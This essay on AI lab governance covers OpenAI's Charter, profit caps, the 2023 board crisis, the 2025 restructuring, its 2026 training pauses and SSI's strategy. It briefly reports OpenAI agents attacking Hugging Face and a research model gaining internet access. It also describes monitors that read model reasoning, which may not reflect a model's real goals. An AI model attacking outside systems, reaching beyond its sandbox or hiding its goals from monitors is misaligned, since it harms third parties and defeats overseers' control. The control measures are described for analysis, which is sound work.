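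OpenAI's Charter promises that if a value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. If the winner-take-all premise is true, keeping that promise would mean giving up the whole prize just as somebody was about to win it. But OpenAI decides whether a rival is careful enough and close enough to qualify, and a lab that considers itself the most careful may never find one. The Charter also contains an early version of Anthropic's argument for competing, since OpenAI wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough.

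By 2019 donations no longer covered OpenAI's plans. It said it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff, and it created a "capped-profit" subsidiary under the non-profit's control (OpenAI, 2019). Its first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, and the non-profit would receive anything above that. In TechCrunch's example, a $10 million investment could return at most $1 billion. Investors signed documents accepting that the Charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. Only directors without a stake could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

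The cap was partly a way to share the profits, but it also had a safety purpose. OpenAI explained in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that it didn't want an incentive to "capture value without bound" and risk deploying something catastrophically dangerous.

In the earlier worked example, first place is worth $1,000 billion and second place $100 billion. Suppose investors own the whole lab, have put in $15 billion and can get back at most ten times that. They would receive $150 billion for first place and $100 billion for second. A three-month delay would then cost them $5 billion instead of $90 billion, and they should prefer to wait if the risk of ruin is above 4%, rather than 16.4%. A cap of 100 times their investment would be $1,500 billion, more than first place is worth, so it wouldn't change their incentives.

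A cap therefore encourages caution only if it is low compared with the prize. OpenAI's later caps may have been low enough. According to the LessWrong post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, the company negotiated them with each investor, and Altman said in 2021 that they were in "single digits". But a low cap also makes shares harder to sell, and OpenAI would need much more money.

### How the board lost in November 2023

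The non-profit's board removed Altman, the chief executive, on 17 November 2023, reportedly in part over safety concerns. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had no seat on the board and couldn't overrule it, but it offered jobs to Altman and any employees who followed him. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to go, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026). Some investors considered suing the directors. Employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back, because his removal put in doubt a planned sale of some of their shares at a company valuation of $86 billion. Sutskever, one of the directors who had voted to remove Altman, changed sides and signed the employees' letter.

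The directors kept their legal powers throughout. They gave in because the staff could move to Microsoft, which had the money and computers to continue the same work, and leave the non-profit in charge of an almost empty company. Anthropic's trustees could face the same threat, since several of its investors also have the computers its researchers would need. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia bought shares in the private placement that accompanied Anthropic's listing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026).

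The comparison is limited because OpenAI's directors gave their staff very little explanation, and the dispute was about whether to trust Sam Altman. Employees might react differently to a board that delayed a particular model and showed them why it was dangerous.

Many of OpenAI's safety researchers left over the following year. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Fortune (2024) that he thought OpenAI was "fairly close" to AGI and not ready to handle it. He said he couldn't speak for all the others but suspected they agreed.

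### The 2025 restructuring

The crisis also led OpenAI to try to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. OpenAI first proposed ending the non-profit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in those states, objected. In October 2025 they accepted a compromise in which the for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation and the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of it.

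OpenAI has removed the cap on its investors' returns. According to the company's *Our structure*, all its owners now hold the same traditional stock, which can rise in value without limit. The foundation received 26%, worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft about 27%. In *Built to benefit everyone*, which announced the restructuring, board chair Taylor (2025) presented it as a way to give the foundation major resources before AGI arrives.

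Without the cap, the investors in the worked example would again tolerate a 16.4% risk of ruin to avoid a delay. The foundation's incentives also changed. It used to receive everything above the investors' caps, so it was the main beneficiary only if OpenAI was extremely successful. Now its wealth rises and falls with the share price. If a delay lowered OpenAI's value by a tenth, the foundation would have $13 billion less to give away. It also holds a warrant for extra shares that pays off only if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion at the time, so its value would have to exceed roughly $5 trillion, ignoring any new shares.

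In return, the two attorneys general secured safety conditions that are stronger on paper than Anthropic's:

| | OpenAI since October 2025 | Anthropic since its listing |
|---|---|---|
| Directors chosen by the foundation or trust | All, and it can replace them at any time | Four of seven |
| What directors weigh on safety questions | Only the mission | The mission, stockholders' interests and the interests of people affected |
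| Direct power over a release | A foundation committee can halt it | None, apart from a veto over some Risk Reports |
| Financial stake of the foundation or trust | 26% of the company | None |
| Who can enforce the arrangement from outside | Two attorneys general | Some long-term stockholders |

The most striking difference is that OpenAI's directors must not consider stockholders' financial interests at all when deciding safety and security issues, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also stop a release that OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow.

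Public officials can enforce these terms. Delaware's attorney general legally represents the non-profit's beneficiaries, "all of humanity", whereas nobody can sue Anthropic's trustees on the public's behalf. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the foundation to give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or a loss of its right to appoint directors. It also lets the attorney general hire experts to review such a change at the foundation's expense, and requires senior managers to be available for quarterly meetings. A San Francisco court settles disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone. However, the notice requirement does not give the attorney general a veto, and the foundation may give up its controlling shares if its own board decides to.

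The obvious weakness is the overlap between the two boards. At the time of the deal, every foundation director except Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, also served on the company's board, and OpenAI had to remove only one of them from the company's board within a year. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) notes that OpenAI didn't answer questions about how it would keep the foundation independent. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), called the foundation's control "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. He overlooks the non-profit board's attempt to do so in November 2023, but that attempt failed, so it hardly weakens his case. The campaign group Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI's original proposal gave the separate non-profit no explicit connection to AI safety,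 and the group expects the attorneys general to take notice if the company breaks the letter or spirit of the new agreements.

It is unclear whether OpenAI still stands by its promise to stop competing. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) omits the promise from a new list of the ideas that guide OpenAI, and Euronews (2026) reported that the company would no longer step aside for a safer rival. That report may be premature, because the Charter is still on OpenAI's website and Delaware made following its principles a condition of the restructuring. Altman expects periods when OpenAI must work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve safety problems before going further, but that is a much weaker commitment than helping a competitor win. Anthropic would be the natural candidate for OpenAI's help, since it leads both the public model rankings and the AI Safety Index, but there is no public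 sign that OpenAI has considered helping it.

### The argument that guardians backfire

Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, compare the two companies in their 2026 paper, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. Gioino reports that the only for-profit businesses they found that had ever given "mission guardians" the power to override investors were these two and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

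When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors decided not to renew the Israeli licensee's agreement. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever's market value fell by more than $20 billion in the next few months. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, which the directors had tried to prevent. Fried thinks OpenAI's board also achieved the opposite of what it wanted in 2023, since Altman stayed and the people most worried about safety left.

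Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's design because a large enough majority of investors could abolish its trust. Fried expects the trustees to back off when investors strongly object, which would avoid a destructive fight. He doubts that OpenAI's current directors are any more constrained than those of 2023, though he thinks they are unlikely to do anything drastic soon. If OpenAI's structure makes a stock market listing difficult, he wouldn't be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to loosen the 2025 agreement.

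This argument makes sense for investors. But trustees who back off whenever investors strongly object can prevail only on matters investors don't feel strongly about, and investors would feel strongly about a long pause. The OpenAI case also supports a different lesson, which is that directors need allies among the staff. The OpenAI directors lost because they had too few, and giving investors a legal right to remove them wouldn't have made them more persuasive.

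The paper also predates Anthropic's listing. If Mowshowitz has read the prospectus correctly, the founders and employees can now overrule the trustees together, so the restraint Fried wanted from investors would now have to come from the people whose work the trustees might want to slow. Three cases are also too few to settle the matter, especially since one is about ice cream rather than AI. Fried himself says that Anthropic's arrangement hasn't been tested.

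### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI's history up to this point suggests that a company gives up caution once it needs enough money. But in the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI interrupted work on its strongest models several times, before Anthropic had publicly delayed any training.

The first interruption was small. OpenAI suspended staff access to a model built for long tasks, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026). The model had failed in new ways that OpenAI's tests had missed, and the company used those failures to write better tests.

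Two events led to the larger pause that OpenAI announced on 18 August. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and it had found early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in its safety framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what stopped:

- Right after the attack, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then restored this work piece by piece.
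- For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. This is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results.
- Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the time of the announcement, as were many jobs involving Astra that it hadn't yet moved to more secure systems.

OpenAI also expanded its automated monitoring. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to confirm that it is a false alarm; otherwise, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitors rely partly on the reasoning that models write as they work. Fortune (2026) points out that this reasoning doesn't always reflect a model's real goals, a risk that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged.

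OpenAI may lose more work to the monitoring than it did to the pause. It estimates that the system adds about 20% to the computing power used to run the models it covers, and The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company won't bill customers for it. If this applied to all of a lab's computing and the lab couldn't get more chips, it would do only 1/1.2, or 83%, as much work, which is like losing two months every year. OpenAI's actual loss is smaller because much of its computing isn't monitored this way, but the loss lasts as long as the monitoring does.

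The second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the pause covered training and evaluation of the company's most capable models. OpenAI has since cut frontier training off from the live internet, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

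#### What the pauses cost

OpenAI said its security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but the commercial effect is hard to see. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier. EconoTimes reports that quarterly performance was nearly 20% below internal projections. OpenAI had also lowered the valuation it was seeking from private investors to $1.25 trillion.

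The pauses are unlikely to be the main cause, although the timing fits. OpenAI kept selling its existing models throughout, so a training pause would reduce revenue only later, by delaying the next model. In mid-November it still released GPT-6.2 Astra, which ranked second only to Anthropic's best model. Anthropic's growth also slowed in the third quarter, though it did not pause training. Even the lower valuation is two and a half times OpenAI's October 2025 valuation.

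The pauses didn't visibly change the order of the leading labs either. Anthropic stayed in first place, and OpenAI remained close behind. According to The Next Web, Anthropic responded to the August announcement by saying it did not need to slow down.

OpenAI's pauses are some evidence against Anthropic's claim, made when it dropped its unconditional promise to pause, that stopping alone might leave the world less safe. OpenAI stopped alone for a few weeks and remained a serious competitor, but its pauses were too short to show what a six-month stop would do. OpenAI was also repairing its own security after its agents had attacked other organisations, and carrying on could have brought lawsuits and new regulation. It deserves more credit for its August decision than for the other, because it stopped over evidence about Astra that only suggested a danger.

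We can learn little about the foundation's power from the August pause, because OpenAI's account describes the work of its security, safety and research teams and doesn't mention the foundation's committee. The company also didn't reduce its ambitions. In the newsletter that covered the pause, it announced that it was joining an Ohio data centre project of about 8 gigawatts.

OpenAI's leaders now talk about slowing down in much the same way as Anthropic's. In September, Pachocki said he hoped the industry would slow down (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). OpenAI has also promised to push for global standards on when development should slow or stop.

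### Safe Superintelligence and the single large bet

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and started SSI a month later with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They planned to build a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, and to sell nothing in the meantime. The company called this "scaling in peace", according to the Chinese technology publication Jiqizhixin (*Ilya新模型要来了？*, 2026).

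Investors accepted the plan, and SSI raised $1 billion at a $5 billion valuation in September 2024 and another $2 billion at a valuation of about $32 billion in 2025. In July 2026 Nvidia took a substantial stake, which SSI said would let it increase its computing power tenfold within a year (Dina, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, 2026). Neither company disclosed the price. Zhidongxi's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026) cites press reports of $5 billion and an estimate by the data firm PitchBook that SSI had already raised $7 billion. These accounts report no valuation more recent than the $32 billion from 2025.

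SSI has no customers, so it avoids several pressures that Anthropic faces. It can hold a model back for a year without losing sales, and no client will leave for a competitor's better model. But its investors earn nothing until it succeeds or somebody buys their shares. Suppose success is worth $1,000 billion and failure nothing. A valuation of $32 billion then implies a 3.2% chance of success, ignoring the extra return that investors want for waiting. If a delay cut that chance by a fifth, as in the earlier example, investors would prefer to go ahead unless the risk of ruin exceeded 20%. The threshold is 16.4% for a lab that could expect $100 billion for coming second, so SSI's investors would tolerate more risk.

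SSI's investors may be more patient than this suggests, and the company may lose less by waiting than a lab with a release schedule does. But SSI has to raise more money before it has any revenue, and investors need some reason to believe in it. According to Zhidongxi, Nvidia decided to invest after looking closely at SSI's secret research, so Sutskever still has to impress investors with his progress, even though he does it in private.

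Outsiders know almost nothing about how SSI would handle a dangerous model. Jiqizhixin reports that after two years the company had published no research, and that its website had long consisted of a short mission statement and a recruitment page. SSI isn't among the twelve companies on METR's list of published safety frameworks, and California's SB 53 doesn't require it to publish one because it has no revenue. Sutskever had seen a guardian structure fail from the inside, and Fried and Reiter note that he didn't give SSI one. The company's caution now depends almost entirely on him and his colleagues.

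SSI is a partial counterexample to the claim that a safety lab needs customers. Sutskever raised billions without any, though few other researchers have his reputation. He helped create AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that started the modern AI boom. The sums are also much smaller than Anthropic's. If SSI has raised $12 billion including Nvidia's money, that would pay for about eight months of Anthropic's computing at its early 2026 rate. A lab that publishes nothing also can't start a race to the top, because its rivals have no practices to copy.

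Sutskever has become less certain about the original plan. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said he now placed more importance on releasing AI gradually, so that people can see what it does and prepare for it. This is close to OpenAI's reason for releasing its models in stages. In August 2026 an investor, Gavin Baker, said on a podcast that SSI planned to release its first model that month, and Globes also expected an announcement in *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). SSI seems not to have released a model by early December. If it starts selling one, it will have to satisfy customers as well as investors.
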